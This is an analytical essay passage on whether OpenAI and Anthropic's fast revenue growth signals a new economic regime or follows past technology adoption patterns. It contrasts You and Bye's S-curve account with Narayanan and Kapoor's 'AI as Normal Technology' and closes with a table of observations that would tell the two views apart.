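The best evidence for a new regime is that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined growth sped up as the companies got bigger. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100 per cent a year. The two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and by mid-August 2026 was growing at a pace of about 7.5 times a year.

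New products tend to spread along an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then saturation. You and Bye suggest that each new level of AI ability may start its own S-curve, in which case total revenue can keep climbing as long as new levels keep arriving. The launch of ChatGPT started one curve and coding agents started another. Large independent projects, or office work outside programming, might start the next. On this view, a forecaster who looks only at how earlier products saturated will keep predicting a slowdown too early.

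The same account also explains how the growth could end. OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold in 2024, after the surge that followed ChatGPT's launch, and coding agents may follow that pattern. You and Bye noted in August that growth in 2026 might already be slowing, and the autumn figures fit that. The yearly pace of growth fell from 11 times in the first quarter to 2.9 times between August and October, slightly below its pace in 2024.

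People have mistaken a burst for a permanent change before. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies widely repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Odlyzko and a colleague found that traffic had grown at roughly that rate in 1995 and 1996, but had then slowed to about doubling each year. Companies that laid cable for the faster pace built far too much.

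In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case against a new regime. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products, and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also compared AI with earlier technologies, saying in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that it looked increasingly likely to be a general-purpose technology like the steam engine or the personal computer.

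Narayanan and Kapoor think that ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months shows very little. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the popular chart showing this record compares ChatGPT with unsuitable products. Social networks are of little use until your friends join, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. They also call Threads "something of a dud" despite its faster start, which seems harsh, since it reportedly had more than 400 million monthly users in August 2025.

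*AI as Normal Technology* focuses on how much people use AI and what for. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its thinking models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes the paper's comparison of generative AI with personal computers, in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

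The two sides disagree less about revenue than they seem to. You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about the rest of the economy, which could change slowly while two companies grow at record speed. Their view therefore gives a forecaster little reason to expect OpenAI to miss next year's target, but more reason to doubt forecasts for 2030, because by then AI companies would need customers to reorganise their work around AI to keep tripling revenue. You and Bye calculate that tripling every year would make AI as large as today's world economy in about six years, so the present pace must either end within that time or transform the economy.

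In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He doubts that even this would bring sudden economic change, because regulation, reliability and the time needed to reorganise work would remain as barriers. A forecaster who agrees can still give some probability to a break from past patterns, particularly for software, where those barriers are lowest.

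### What would separate the two views

The forecaster should write down in advance which results would suggest that the past is still a guide and which would suggest that it isn't. Otherwise it is easy to treat every surge as proof of a new regime and every pause as proof against one. The thresholds for these results are a matter of judgement.

| Observation | Expected if older classes still apply | Expected in a new regime |
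|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August 2027 | Below $200 billion | $315 billion or more |
| Share of generative AI users who use it every day | Up a few points from 25 per cent in a year | 40 per cent or more by mid-2027 |
| Where new revenue comes from | Still mostly coding | Another kind of work matches coding's growth |
| Growth during long gaps between major models | Slows as existing products saturate | Stays fast as customers find new uses |

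The second row starts with figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* By May 2026, 62 per cent of people surveyed used generative AI. Nearly 90 per cent of them used it every week, but only a quarter, or about 16 per cent of everyone surveyed, used it daily. Daily use is a better test than the number who have tried AI, because a person who tries a free chatbot once has not changed how they work.

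The last row is the weakest test. Fast growth between model releases could come from old products still spreading, which You and Bye expect to continue for a while even if progress stops. Revenue can also mislead in the other direction, since price cuts lower it while use keeps rising. A run rate between $200 billion and $315 billion would be consistent with both views, so the forecaster should change *w* very little.
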